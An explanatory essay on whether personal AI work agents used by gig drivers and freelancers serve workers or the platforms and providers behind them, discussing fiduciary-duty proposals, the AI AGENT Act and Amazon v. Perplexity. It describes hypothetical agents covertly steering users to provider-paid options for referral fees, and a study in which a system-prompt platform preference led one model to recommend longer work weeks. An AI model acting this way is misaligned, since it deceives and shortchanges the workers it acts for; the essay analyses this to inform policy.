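# Whose interests a personal AI work agent serves when platforms shape its options

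## What a work agent is and how a worker can lose by using one

A work agent is software that finds, judges, accepts, declines or negotiates work on a person's behalf. Drivers use work agents to sort ride requests, freelancers use them to draft bids, and job seekers use them to fill in application forms. Workers get much of this work through labour platforms, which are online services such as Uber, DoorDash and Upwork that match workers with paid jobs and set some or all of the terms. A work agent's provider is the company or group that builds or runs it. A loyal agent acts in the worker's interests, rather than the provider's or the platform's, within the task the worker has delegated.

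There are two reasons to doubt the agent's loyalty to the worker. The agent's provider may make more money when the worker takes a job that suits somebody else. The platform also decides which jobs an agent can see and what it can know about them, so even an agent with no divided interests may find the worker a poor job. The two problems look the same to the worker because both result in low pay.

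### From offer to payment

Ride-hailing has the simplest sequence. A passenger requests a trip, and the platform's software picks a driver to offer it to. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2026* lists location as the most important factor, but the software optimises across all current trips. A driver may therefore be offered a passenger who is not the nearest, because the pairing shortens waits overall. The driver sees the expected earnings and, in most markets, the pick-up point, destination and travel time. The driver then has about 15 seconds to answer, according to The Hustle's *The third-party apps Uber and Lyft are trying to kill*.

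Uber used to base drivers' pay on time and distance. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported that Uber was replacing that method in several large US cities with an algorithm "based on several factors", and that Uber had not made clear what all of them were. Dynamic pay is pay that a platform computes for each job using an undisclosed formula. The take rate is the platform's share of what the customer pays, which Consumer Reports (2026) put at between 43% and 49.5% of each fare for Uber and Lyft.

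Freelancers have to look for work by browsing jobs that clients post with budgets, then bidding on them. Clients choose on price and reputation because they cannot observe a stranger's quality before hiring. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which models this process, also describes how the platform's ranking affects which freelancers a client sees. A good bid can therefore lose without being read.

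In both kinds of market, the platform decides what to disclose about a job before the worker commits, which jobs or workers come first, and what to reward. Uber sends drivers tailored promotions. The Rideshare Guy's *Lyft Introducing A New AI Tool For Drivers* reports that drivers who reach Elite status in Lyft's points scheme get better scheduled trips. A platform can tie such rewards to a worker's acceptance rate, the share of offered jobs the worker accepts, though Uber says its US drivers can decline any request without penalty.

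The last control is deactivation, in which the platform suspends or closes a worker's account and so ends the worker's access to jobs there. Uber says it explains each deactivation and has a person examine every request for review. *OpenCourier* (2025), summarising earlier research on delivery and ride-hailing work, describes platforms that close accounts without a clear reason and sometimes by mistake. These claims do not strictly contradict each other, because Uber is describing its own procedure and the research covers platforms more generally. All of these controls apply whether a person or an agent is using the account.

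### The agents in use

The simplest work agents are offer filters for drivers. Philbrook's *Mystro vs GigU* compares two popular ones. Mystro connects to the driver's accounts on Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other platforms, and automatically accepts or declines requests based on the minimum fare and minimum rate per mile the driver sets. According to its app-store listing, after accepting a job on one platform it takes the driver offline on the others, then brings them back online when the trip ends. GigU reads offers from the phone's screen instead of connecting to the accounts. It colours each offer, for example green or red, and the driver accepts or declines it. Maxymo is another offer filter.

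A driver who types a minimum into one of these apps is stating a rough reservation wage, the lowest pay at which a worker will take a job. The app compares numbers with thresholds, which doesn't require AI in the current sense of the word. Mystro costs $18.99 a month and GigU $6.95, and both claim in their marketing that drivers can earn up to 30% more. Philbrook prefers Mystro for regular drivers. That preference calls for some caution because the comparison ran in the Rideshare Guy newsletter, and Gibbins disclosed in *Lyft blocks Mystro* that Harry, the founder of the Rideshare Guy site, advised Mystro.

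Other tools write job applications. Jobply's *Find Better Jobs and Complete Applications Faster* advertises a browser extension that fills in employers' application forms and writes a résumé and cover letter for each role. The user can check every answer first or switch on automatic submission. General AI agents can do more, because they weren't built specifically for job hunting. OpenAI released an early one, Operator, in January 2025. It uses a web browser as a person would, by typing, clicking and scrolling. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes its release as a turning point from software that produces text to software that acts. Such an agent can in principle operate any account its user can log into, including one on a labour platform.

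An agent's loyalty depends less on what it does than on who provides it. Mystro, GigU and Jobply are outside agents, meaning that someone other than the labour platform provides them. All three are commercial products. GigU, for example, comes from a Rio startup formerly called StopClub (WageIndicator, *Uber Ordered to Provide Data on Operations and Driver Bans Since 2020*, 2025). The makers of all three apps sell to workers and so have some reason to please them. Lyft, however, has warned drivers against such apps.

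Platforms supply and pay for some work agents. Uber Assistant answers drivers' questions about where and when to work, such as whether the airport is worth the trip or whether to switch from rides to deliveries at lunchtime. OpenAI (2026), whose models run it, reported in May 2026 that hundreds of thousands of US drivers had access to the experimental version. OpenAI lists repeat use and more productive time on the platform among the good results. Both plainly benefit Uber and may benefit the driver too. But a driver might do better by opening a rival's app for an hour, and OpenAI's account covers only guidance about Uber's own marketplace. Commentators at The Rideshare Guy have asked whether the assistant helps drivers earn or steers them to where Uber needs coverage, but their suspicion is not based on measurements. Lyft has announced a similar tool, Earnings Assistant.

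Upwork's agent, Uma, assists both freelancers and the clients who hire them. According to Upwork (2025), Uma began drafting freelancers' proposals in autumn 2024. Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS* (2025) describes how it also interviews candidates and reviews proposals for clients. Uma may therefore help a freelancer write a bid and then help the client judge it. Freelancers on the basic plan get a limited number of queries a week, while those on the Freelancer Plus plan get unlimited use. Upwork (2026) announced spring features aimed at small and medium-sized businesses that hire.

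Workers have built their own software for years, mostly to gather evidence. *FairFare* (2025) traces these tools from Turkopticon, which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used to rate the people posting jobs, to the Shipt Calculator, which automated the collection and analysis of workers' data. None of these tools chooses jobs for workers. In one worker-led study, Rideshare Drivers United analysed 12,000 rides by 55 California drivers and found earnings of $6.20 an hour after expenses.

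Agents that workers run together are still proposals. *OpenCourier* sets out an open protocol that communities could use to run delivery platforms they own, which is more a base for such agents than an agent itself. For *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers*, Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues (2026) held design sessions with 27 freelancers, who asked for "auxiliary" AI that people guide and that helps freelancers work with one another. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* studies markets in which AI agents bid against each other for jobs, but only in simulation. By contrast, the filters, writing tools, platform assistants and general browser agents are all in use in late 2026.

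### Loyalty, competence and obedience

The word "agent" has an older meaning in law. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of the American rules that Kolt applies to AI, describes a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, which means the agent owes the principal loyalty and must put the principal's interests before its own. With a work agent, the worker is in the principal's position. But software can't easily be said to consent, so any legal duty would more naturally fall on the provider. Kolt uses both this legal framework and economists' theory of delegation to identify what can go wrong, including problems with loyalty, unequal information and the limits of an agent's authority.

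An agent's loyalty is easy to confuse with its competence. A filter that miscalculates the drive to the pick-up point costs the driver money, but it does not serve anyone else's interests. A skilled agent may do more harm than a clumsy one if it uses its skill for the platform.

Obedience also differs from loyalty. Suppose a driver sets a minimum of $2 a mile, and the last offer of the night is a 20-mile trip at $1.90 a mile that ends on the driver's own street. An obedient filter declines the trip, whereas a loyal human assistant would have asked the driver first. Software can also obey perfectly and still be disloyal if its instructions come from the provider and the worker has never seen them.

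### Dividing up a loss

A worker who takes a poor job through an agent can have lost out at three separate points. In an invented example, the best job in the market would net a courier £20 an hour after costs. The platform shows the courier only a handful of jobs, the best of which would net £16. It also leaves out some facts about them, such as the likely wait at the restaurant, so the job that looks best on the disclosed facts would net only £14. The agent picks a different job, which nets £13.

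| Job | Net per hour | Further loss | Where the loss arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the market | £20 | | |
| Best one shown | £16 | £4 | The platform withholds options |
| Best choice on disclosed facts | £14 | £2 | The platform withholds information |
| The agent's pick | £13 | £1 | The agent chooses badly or disloyally |

The courier earns £7 an hour less than the best job pays, and the agent accounts for only £1 of that gap. A flawless agent working from the same offers and facts would raise the courier's pay only to £14 an hour.

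The £4 does not prove that the platform behaved badly. Another courier may have got the £20 job, and a platform that matches everyone at once cannot give every worker the best job. Some agents may also be able to get more than £14. An agent that watches several platforms sees more jobs, and one with other workers' pay records can guess at some of what the platform leaves out. In Europe, a worker can also file a data access request, a legal demand for the personal data a company holds on them, as under Article 15 of the GDPR. On a single job, a careless agent may get the £16 by luck, so the division makes sense as an average over many jobs.

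It also compares the agent with an ideal rather than with the worker deciding alone. If a tired courier with 15 seconds to decide would have taken a job netting £11, an agent that finds one netting £13 is worth having despite its faults.

The last pound corresponds to a formal idea in *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, September 2026), a paper on how to tax people whose working decisions an AI agent makes. In the paper's model, the agent ranks each option by Û + b, where Û is the agent's estimate of the worker's welfare and b is anything else that counts in the ranking, such as a platform's interest in completed work. Delegation is faithful when Û matches the worker's true preferences, the agent's estimate of the worker's productivity is correct, and b is zero. If the agent also faces the same options as the worker and settles ties the same way, it chooses what the worker would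 have chosen.

Because of the proviso about the same options, an agent can meet all three conditions and still leave the courier £4 worse off if it never saw the better job. The £2 loss is harder to classify. Productivity in the model is what a given amount of work brings in, and a platform that hides the wait at the restaurant gives the agent a wrong figure for it. On a strict reading, the agent is then unfaithful, though it has done nothing wrong. The three-part division attributes that £2 loss to the platform.

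Zhang and colleagues also tested AI models on an invented choice of working hours, and the results suggest that the last pound needs dividing again. They gave each model a table of 27 possible working weeks, from 5 to 70 hours, with the income, unmet need and fatigue for each and a score combining them. Told to act as a personal assistant and maximise the score, five models picked the top-scoring week in all 450 runs. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers removed the scores and gave only the formula for them. The models then found the best week in 26 of 90 tries, and Anthropic's Claude accounted for 18 of the 26. With neither scores nor formula, they found it in 3 of 89 tries, which is unsurprising because they hadn't been told how to weigh money against fatigue. The failures in the follow-up came from a lack of competence or from not knowing what the worker wanted.

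The researchers then tested loyalty by adding a platform's preference for more completed work to the instructions. The model labelled GPT-mini recommended a week longer than the top-scoring one in 196 of 720 runs, while Claude kept to the top-scoring week in 711 of 720. The same conflicting instruction swayed one model far more often than the other, though each run was a single recommendation from a made-up table and no one worked the hours.

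There are five competing positions on how to keep a work agent loyal, and they address different parts of the £7. Supporters of a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put another person's interests before one's own in a defined relationship, would place it on the agent's provider to address the last pound. Supporters of a delegation right would entitle workers to have an agent of their choosing use their accounts for them, even if the platform objects. The platforms reply that outside agents harm customers and other workers, and that a platform should be free to exclude such agents. Those who would first regulate pay and management on the platforms point to the £4 and the £2, which no duty on the agent can restore. Advocates of agents owned jointly by workers want to eliminate the provider's separate interest, and to pool members' records so that the agent has more information than the platform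 discloses.

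## The case for a legal duty of loyalty on the agent's provider

A work agent's provider can make money from a worker's choices without the worker knowing. A labour platform might pay the provider a referral fee for every job the agent accepts there. The provider might sell what it learns about the worker, such as the lowest fare a driver will take. Or the provider might be the labour platform itself, which earns a share of each completed job even if the worker could have had a better one elsewhere. People who want to make providers fiduciaries think the law should stop them from pursuing such interests at the worker's expense.

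### How a provider can profit from a worse choice

Legal scholars have mostly explored these conflicts through invented shopping examples. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it from another seller for $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The user has the item, is within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. AI companies commonly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Riedl and Desai think this agent was helpful and did no apparent harm. But a human agent who did the same would have breached the duty of loyalty.

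The example also applies to work. Suppose a courier sets a minimum of £12 an hour, and the agent accepts a job at £13 while passing over one at £15 from a platform that pays the agent's provider nothing. The agent has followed the courier's instruction, but the courier earns £2 an hour less than they could have.

Companies can already build in such a preference. When they deploy an AI model, they normally add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. OpenAI's Model Specification of February 2025, a document on how its models should behave, put the deploying platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. In one of its examples, an assistant declines to give information about a competitor's product and offers to talk about the seller's own. That suits a shop's assistant, which represents the seller, but Riedl and Desai worry about an agent that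 follows similar instructions when a user relies on it to shop for them. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a platform's preference to a model's system prompt can change what the model recommends.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief published in August 2026 by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), proposes a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy AI agents. It discusses Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in April 2025, which buys products for shoppers from other shops' websites. Shoppers get more choice, while Amazon keeps them in its app and can collect data on what they buy from competitors. Amazon doesn't tell shoppers how the agent weighs their interests against Amazon's profit margins and advertising relationships. The brief identifies an incentive for Amazon to favor itself, but it doesn't measure whether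 shoppers got worse deals. Uber Assistant raises a similar concern for drivers.

### Why the duty would fall on companies and need a statute

Agency law has long dealt with human agents who have conflicts of interest. According to Kolt, the duty of loyalty forbids an agent to gain materially from transactions made for the principal, support the other side in a transaction, compete with the principal or help competitors, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. A human agent who took a platform's referral fee, or sold the platform information about the lowest fare a driver would accept, would break these rules.

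The loyalty rules are strict. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone who sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If the agent finds them for $9,000, it can't bill the principal $10,000 and keep the difference, even though the principal would get what they asked for at the price they expected.

Kolt gives two reasons why AI agents call for a general duty of loyalty. First, users may not know that a conflict of interest exists, and the duty is meant to reveal conflicts before they do harm. Second, users can't write instructions that cover every contingency. A driver who tells an agent to accept trips above $2 a mile is unlikely to add that it must ignore any fees its provider gets from Lyft.

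None of this binds the software itself. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, though Kolt notes that the passage includes the words "at present", which leave room for change. Penalties would have little effect on software because it doesn't by default value money or freedom. Programming an agent to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that software has no assets to pay a judgment, so they would place the duty on the developers that train the underlying models and the deployers that offer agents to users. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) similarly answers the objection that a tool such as a hammer can't owe anyone a duty by saying that the companies that design and deploy conversational agents can.

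Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts alone will impose the duty on those companies. An agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, and a driver who can change Mystro's settings doesn't directly control the company behind it. The history of a related idea supports their view. Some legal scholars have argued for treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", but LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* observed that no court had yet identified one under the common law, and recommended the idea as a model for legislation instead.

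Even if courts recognised a duty of loyalty, a provider might use its contract to escape it. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to the AI conference ICLR 2026, points out that parties can modify fiduciary duties by contract, and that users routinely accept terms of service without any bargaining power. To protect workers, a statute would have to create a duty that they can't sign away.

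Genasci Smith and colleagues see some value in requiring providers to disclose their conflicts of interest, a lighter measure than a duty of loyalty, but think it leaves the main problem unsolved. Disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to assess it, and who can go elsewhere if they dislike the terms. Users may also never see which options the agent rejected or how it chose. A driver with 15 seconds to respond to an offer could know that the provider takes fees from Lyft and still not know whether a fee determined the agent's choice of this trip.

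### Four obligations for a driver's agent

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that the duty include at least four obligations, which a hypothetical agent can illustrate. The agent watches two ride-hailing platforms and accepts trips for a driver. The smaller platform pays the agent's provider 50 cents for each of its trips that the agent accepts. The larger platform offers a trip that would net the driver $18, while the smaller one offers a trip of the same length that would net $16.50. The agent accepts the $16.50 trip.

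The provider would have to disclose the 50 cents, because the proposal would require developers and deployers to reveal any material commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, including referral fees, affiliate arrangements and revenue sharing. Genasci Smith and colleagues present this as an extension of the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) guidelines on endorsements, which already call for disclosing connections that might affect a recommendation's credibility.

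Disclosing the fee would not excuse the choice. Providers must also make sure their agents don't steer users towards the provider's products or partners in ways that "materially undermine" the user's interests. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act contains a similar prohibition. A single loss of $1.50 is hardly material, but if the agent makes the same choice 300 times a year, the driver loses $450 and the provider collects $150. A regulator would need to look at the pattern, because no single trip would seem worth investigating.

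The driver's records need protection too. A list of the trips a driver accepted and declined nearly reveals the lowest pay the driver will take, which a platform could use to set its offers. Under a duty of loyalty, the provider could use the records only to carry out the driver's instructions, and would need informed consent to sell them, train models on them or use them for advertising. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare this with the rule for lawyers, who breach their duty if they trade shares on a client's information, even if the client loses nothing. By the same logic, the driver wouldn't have to prove that selling the records had lowered any fare.

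Finally, the agent would need the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, or before acting in sensitive domains listed in a statute. Genasci Smith and colleagues reject requiring approval for every step because it would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The driver's agent could keep accepting ordinary trips on its own, but it should probably ask before agreeing to a platform's new contract terms or answering a deactivation notice. A freelancer's agent might have to ask before sending a bid that commits the freelancer to three months' work.

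### Extending the duty to work

Genasci Smith and colleagues, who write about consumers, would begin with sectors such as health care and finance, where fiduciary duties to patients and clients already exist. Their legal model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, under which a company is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. On that model, a provider would owe the driver loyalty when its agent chose trips, but could still set its subscription price in its own interest.

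A statute for work would have to cover people who use an agent to earn money, since a self-employed driver may not count as a consumer. This looks like a fairly small step, because the FTC has already brought a case, cited by Genasci Smith and colleagues, against Ascend Ecom for false claims about AI tools that would help users earn cash. California's Talent Agencies Act, which covers agencies that find work for others, is another precedent. As *Agents Aren't Agents* describes it, the Act requires talent agencies to hold a licence and prohibits them from dividing their fees with employers. A similar rule for work agents would ban the 50-cent fee outright. That would be easier to enforce than a rule that depended on whether the fee had swayed a particular choice.

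A duty of loyalty is harder to apply to agents that platforms supply. *Agents Aren't Agents* considers a traveller who asks an airline's own AI agent to book a cheap flight, and concludes that the traveller is at best a third party dealing with the airline. A driver who asks Uber Assistant where to work may be in the same position, so a statute would have to state that the platform owes the driver loyalty. Upwork's Uma presents a further problem because it assists both freelancers and clients. Agency law lets an agent serve several principals only if all of them consent. If the same rule applied to Uma, Upwork would need consent from both groups, or might have to separate the two services.

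Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the duty covers advice. Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply it when an agent acts with delegated authority on a user's behalf, which describes Mystro accepting a trip better than Uber Assistant recommending the airport. Erickson instead bases the duty on how companies design conversational agents to come across as attentive and competent advisers. A company that does this should take on an adviser's responsibilities to serve the user's best interests, deal openly with conflicts and protect privacy. If a driver asked Uber Assistant whether to switch to Lyft for the evening, it would have to disclose Uber's interest in the answer, or decline to answer if the conflict was serious enough. Mystro doesn't converse with drivers, so Erickson's reasoning wouldn't obviously apply to it, and a law that covered both products would need both grounds.

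A worker's best interests are also harder to identify than the cheaper of two identical products. For example, a driver may want to work a 14-hour day. Erickson doesn't want agents to act as moral authorities, and suggests considering how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it falls on other people. Because a tired driver endangers others, an agent might reasonably warn the driver and, in an extreme case, stop accepting trips.

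A provider with thousands of drivers may not be able to make such judgements for each of them. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, by Richards and Hartzog, defends a similar duty for companies that hold personal data. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty*, they argue that companies could focus on the best interests of a reasonable user instead of every individual. This would make the duty more practical, but it would do little for the driver who wants a badly paid last trip because it ends at home.

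### Catching a breach

Workers would rarely be able to enforce the duty by suing. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that users can't see breaches and that each user's loss is typically small. Few drivers would go to court over $450 a year. But if the invented agent had 100,000 drivers, together they would lose $45 million a year and the provider would collect $15 million. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that Congress require companies to report incidents to the FTC, including ones that cause financial damage, but a provider that profits from steering has little reason to report it.

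Changing the burden of proof might work better. Richards and Hartzog propose rebuttable presumptions of disloyalty, and Kolt adapts the idea to AI agents, which would have to explain how their actions promote the user's interests. The provider in the example would then have to account for the $16.50 trip. That would be easy for a simple filter that compares each offer with thresholds the driver set, but much harder for an agent built on a language model. According to Kolt, it is an open scientific question what such an agent "knows" and whether it communicates this accurately. *Agents Aren't Agents* also warns that providers facing liability may discard their logs, so the law would have to require them to keep records of the offers their agents received.

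Riedl and Desai put more faith in voluntary practice. They would have companies train AI agents to be loyal. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is working with Consumer Reports on a handbook that would ground duties of care and loyalty in business practice. Riedl and Desai also argue that good practice can protect a company in court. In their example, eBay spent almost $20 million a year on a system that helped companies deal with counterfeit goods, and it won its case against Tiffany as a result. Tiffany could sue eBay, but drivers have no settled claim against the provider of a disloyal work agent, so the example supports a legal duty at least as well as it supports self-regulation.

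### Duties to users and duties to shareholders

Legal scholars have already debated fiduciary duties for social media and search companies. *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin, 2020) restates the theory of information fiduciaries. Balkin argues that the law should require digital companies that collect people's data to be loyal to their users, because users depend on these companies and are vulnerable to them.

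Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, objected that directors of companies such as Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders. A duty to users would divide the directors' loyalties, because what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Khan and Pozen thought that shareholders' interests would prevail under Delaware law, which governs Facebook's directors, and that companies would weaken their duties to users to avoid threatening the firm's value.

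Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replied that Khan and Pozen misread corporate law. Delaware law requires directors to use their discretion within the legal limits on the company. A director who deliberately lets the company break a duty to its users may be personally liable for acting in bad faith, even if the breach made money. A duty to users would therefore give directors a reason to put users first. Tuch also found that financial firms have owed comparable duties to clients, and that courts, policymakers and commentators had not identified the conflict Khan and Pozen describe. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* (2026) is more cautious, crediting Tuch with a partial answer and calling the relationship between privacy and corporate law under-studied.

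Tuch's reply is convincing on the main legal point. A minimum wage also costs shareholders money, and directors can't ignore it for that reason. Khan and Pozen's argument about business models is harder to answer. In *Symposium*, a post introducing their article, they wrote that Facebook would have little economic incentive to put users first as long as advertisers were its only paying customers. This is less of a problem for Mystro, since drivers pay for it. But Uber earns money from trips on its own platform and would lose some if its assistant told drivers when a rival paid more. Tuch leaves open whether fiduciary duties would disrupt companies' business models, and argues that if they did, the question would be whether the change was desirable. Uber might respond to such a duty by withdrawing its assistant, leaving drivers to use outside agents or none.

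Khan and Pozen also questioned whether users could give informed consent. They cited surveys in which over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that the company collected data to classify their interests and traits. The surveys covered social media users, but they cast doubt on any rule that would let a work agent's provider sell a driver's records once the driver had ticked a consent box.

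### What a loyal provider can't restore

If the law worked perfectly and every provider were loyal, the courier in the earlier example would net at most £14 an hour instead of £13, and less if the agent lacked skill. The courier would still lose £4 to hidden jobs and £2 to hidden facts.

A broad duty might recover a little more. Under the Restatement, agents must make reasonable efforts to tell the principal facts that they know, or should know, the principal would want. A provider whose agents had recorded thousands of restaurant waits could warn the courier about a slow kitchen and so win back part of the £2. But the limits on data use that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose would probably require the provider to get the other couriers' consent before using their records.

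If the platform supplies the agent, it may already know how long the restaurant takes. A duty covering everything the platform knows would force it to reveal what it now leaves out. But Genasci Smith and colleagues limit the duty to the delegated task, and the platform could argue that it withholds the information as marketplace operator rather than as the courier's agent. Lawmakers could write the statute to rule out that argument, but they would then be regulating what platforms disclose about jobs and would have little reason to limit the benefit to workers who use an agent.

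Khan and Pozen feared that fiduciary duties would make people complacent about platforms' structural power, and this concern has some force for labour platforms. A courier whose agent came with a legal guarantee of loyalty might assume that £14 an hour was the most anyone could earn. The platform could also block the agent, and a duty on the agent's provider would give the courier no right to make the platform readmit it.

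## The case for a right to bring an agent onto the platform

A loyal agent can't help a worker who can't connect it to the platform. In the invented courier example, a flawless agent would find a job netting £14 an hour, while the tired courier choosing alone would settle for £11. A platform that blocks the agent therefore costs the courier £3 an hour, three times what a duty of loyalty on the agent's provider could recover. Supporters of a delegation right want the law to stop platforms from blocking agents.

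Platforms can keep agents out by forbidding automated access in their terms of service, detecting and blocking the software, suing the company behind it or closing the user's account. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times among the companies whose terms restrict automated access, and notes that the head of product at X threatened to ban users who experimented with such access. Lyft has warned drivers against offer filters.

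### Agents on the user's side

In 2025 Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argued for "agent advocates", which work for the user, and warned about platform agents, which serve the platform that supplies them. Pattison and colleagues, who include Kolt and Lazar, build on that argument. An agent that works across several services makes it easier for its user to leave any one of them and reduces the user's dependence on each platform's default settings. It could also give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy now get from brokers and personal assistants.

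Such an agent could compare offers for workers who use several platforms. Suppose the courier's best job on one platform nets £14 an hour and a second platform offers one that nets £18. An agent with access to both would earn the courier another £4 an hour without either platform changing what it discloses. An agent with access to only one platform's jobs couldn't do this, even if it owed the courier a duty of loyalty.

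Pattison and colleagues, writing about consumers, propose that anyone entitled to use an online service should be able to use it through an authenticated agent, with "a strong presumption against that access being blocked". The agent gains no entitlement of its own. They compare it to a person who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't, because blocking that person would also block the patient. They also compare it to a web browser, which a site doesn't choose for its visitors.

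The case for letting an agent act for a worker is stronger for finding and choosing work than for doing it. Platforms already stop users from lending their accounts to other people, and one could argue that the same rule should cover software. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend who borrows an account might otherwise have paid for one, whereas software would never have been a customer. That reply doesn't fit work very well. A ride-hailing platform has a better reason to forbid account sharing, because passengers need to know who is driving, but that reason doesn't apply to an agent that only accepts trips. A client who hires a particular writer, however, may object if the agent that wrote the bid also writes the article.

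A concrete risk can override the presumption. Pattison and colleagues would allow a restriction on agents if it actually reduces the risk, no milder measure would work, and its drawbacks don't outweigh its benefits. Server load, fraud and other people's privacy are legitimate concerns, but protecting the platform's competitive position is not. Suppose an offer filter checks for new trips so often that it slows Uber's servers. Uber could limit how often the filter checks, so a total ban would fail the test. Uber would have a weaker case if it complained that the filter declines low-paying trips too quickly, since Uber says its US drivers can decline any request without penalty.

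Platforms would also have to disclose how they treat agents, and agents would have to identify themselves and the people they act for. Secret interference is a particular danger for drivers, who have about 15 seconds to answer an offer. A platform could make a filter useless by delaying its connection for a few seconds, and the driver might blame the filter. But identification tells the platform which workers use agents, and a platform that sets pay individually could take advantage of that. Pattison and colleagues would let agents keep their users anonymous where the users could have remained anonymous themselves, but that doesn't help a driver whose account is in their own name.

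### Amazon v. Perplexity

Current US law offers little support for a general delegation right. Pattison and colleagues think antitrust law is unpromising because the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. They think the FTC could act against narrower practices, such as a platform claiming to give open access while quietly blocking agents.

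The main US court test of agents using customers' accounts is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose agent buys things on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued under computer hacking law, and a court temporarily barred the agent in March 2026 (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). Pattison and colleagues read that ruling as a move towards requiring agents to have permission from both the user and the platform, which would give every platform a veto.

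On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, lifted the ban. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the court's reasoning: the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

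Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", as reported in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling helps the providers of work agents, at least in the western states. If the driver is the one accessing Uber, Uber would struggle to sue the company behind Mystro for hacking. But the ruling falls well short of a delegation right. The court was judging Amazon's chances at an early stage and did not decide the whole case. Rijo concludes that no statute lets retailers bar agents, but platforms can block software or ban it in their terms of service without one. Pattison and colleagues cite *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a case about automated collection of public data,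 as legal backing for such bans.

The court's reasoning could even expose workers to more risk. If the user is the one accessing the site, the user may be held responsible for breaking the platform's terms. A shopper who loses an Amazon account can buy elsewhere, but a driver who loses an Uber account may lose most of their income.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a statutory right to delegate. Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. Davis Wright Tremaine, a US law firm, describes four main components of the introduced bill: the right to delegate, platforms' duty to provide interfaces, agents' duties to their users, and registration with the FTC. The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) sets out each in detail. The U.S. Senate record shows that the bill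 went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and it appears to have gone no further.

Under the draft, each "end user" of a large online platform could appoint one or more agents to manage their online interactions, "electronic commerce decisions", content and account settings. The agents would act "on the same terms as a user", through a separate interface that the platform would have to maintain. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. GigU, which reads offers from the phone's screen, would not benefit from this interface unless its makers rebuilt the app to use it.

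Platforms would have to offer the interface on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. They could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. Changing the interface to undermine agents would itself be a violation. A platform could refuse an agent on security grounds if the platform had filed its standards with the FTC, which would publish them. It would then have to explain the refusal to the FTC and to the agent's provider, who would have 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. A platform could also cut off an agent if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud, its provider had failed to register or its user had withdrawn consent.

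In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) traces these provisions to telephone regulation. In the 1968 *Carterfone* decision, US regulators ruled that telephone monopolies had to let customers attach their own devices to the network. Goodman also warns that the EU has found similar interoperability rules hard to enforce against Meta and Apple.

In return for access, agents would owe duties to their users. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or depart from the user's directions and reasonable expectations. It would have to keep records of its actions and show them to the user on request. It could not use the user's data for advertising, sale or any other secondary commercial purpose. Users could not waive these duties. That is stricter than the proposal by Genasci Smith and colleagues, which would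 let a provider sell a driver's records with the driver's informed consent.

The ban on self-dealing needs better wording. It covers benefits to the "custodial user agent", which the draft defines as the software, but the 50-cent referral fee in the earlier example goes to the provider. A court might apply the ban anyway, or hold that a driver reasonably expects an agent not to take such fees, but the draft could simply name the provider.

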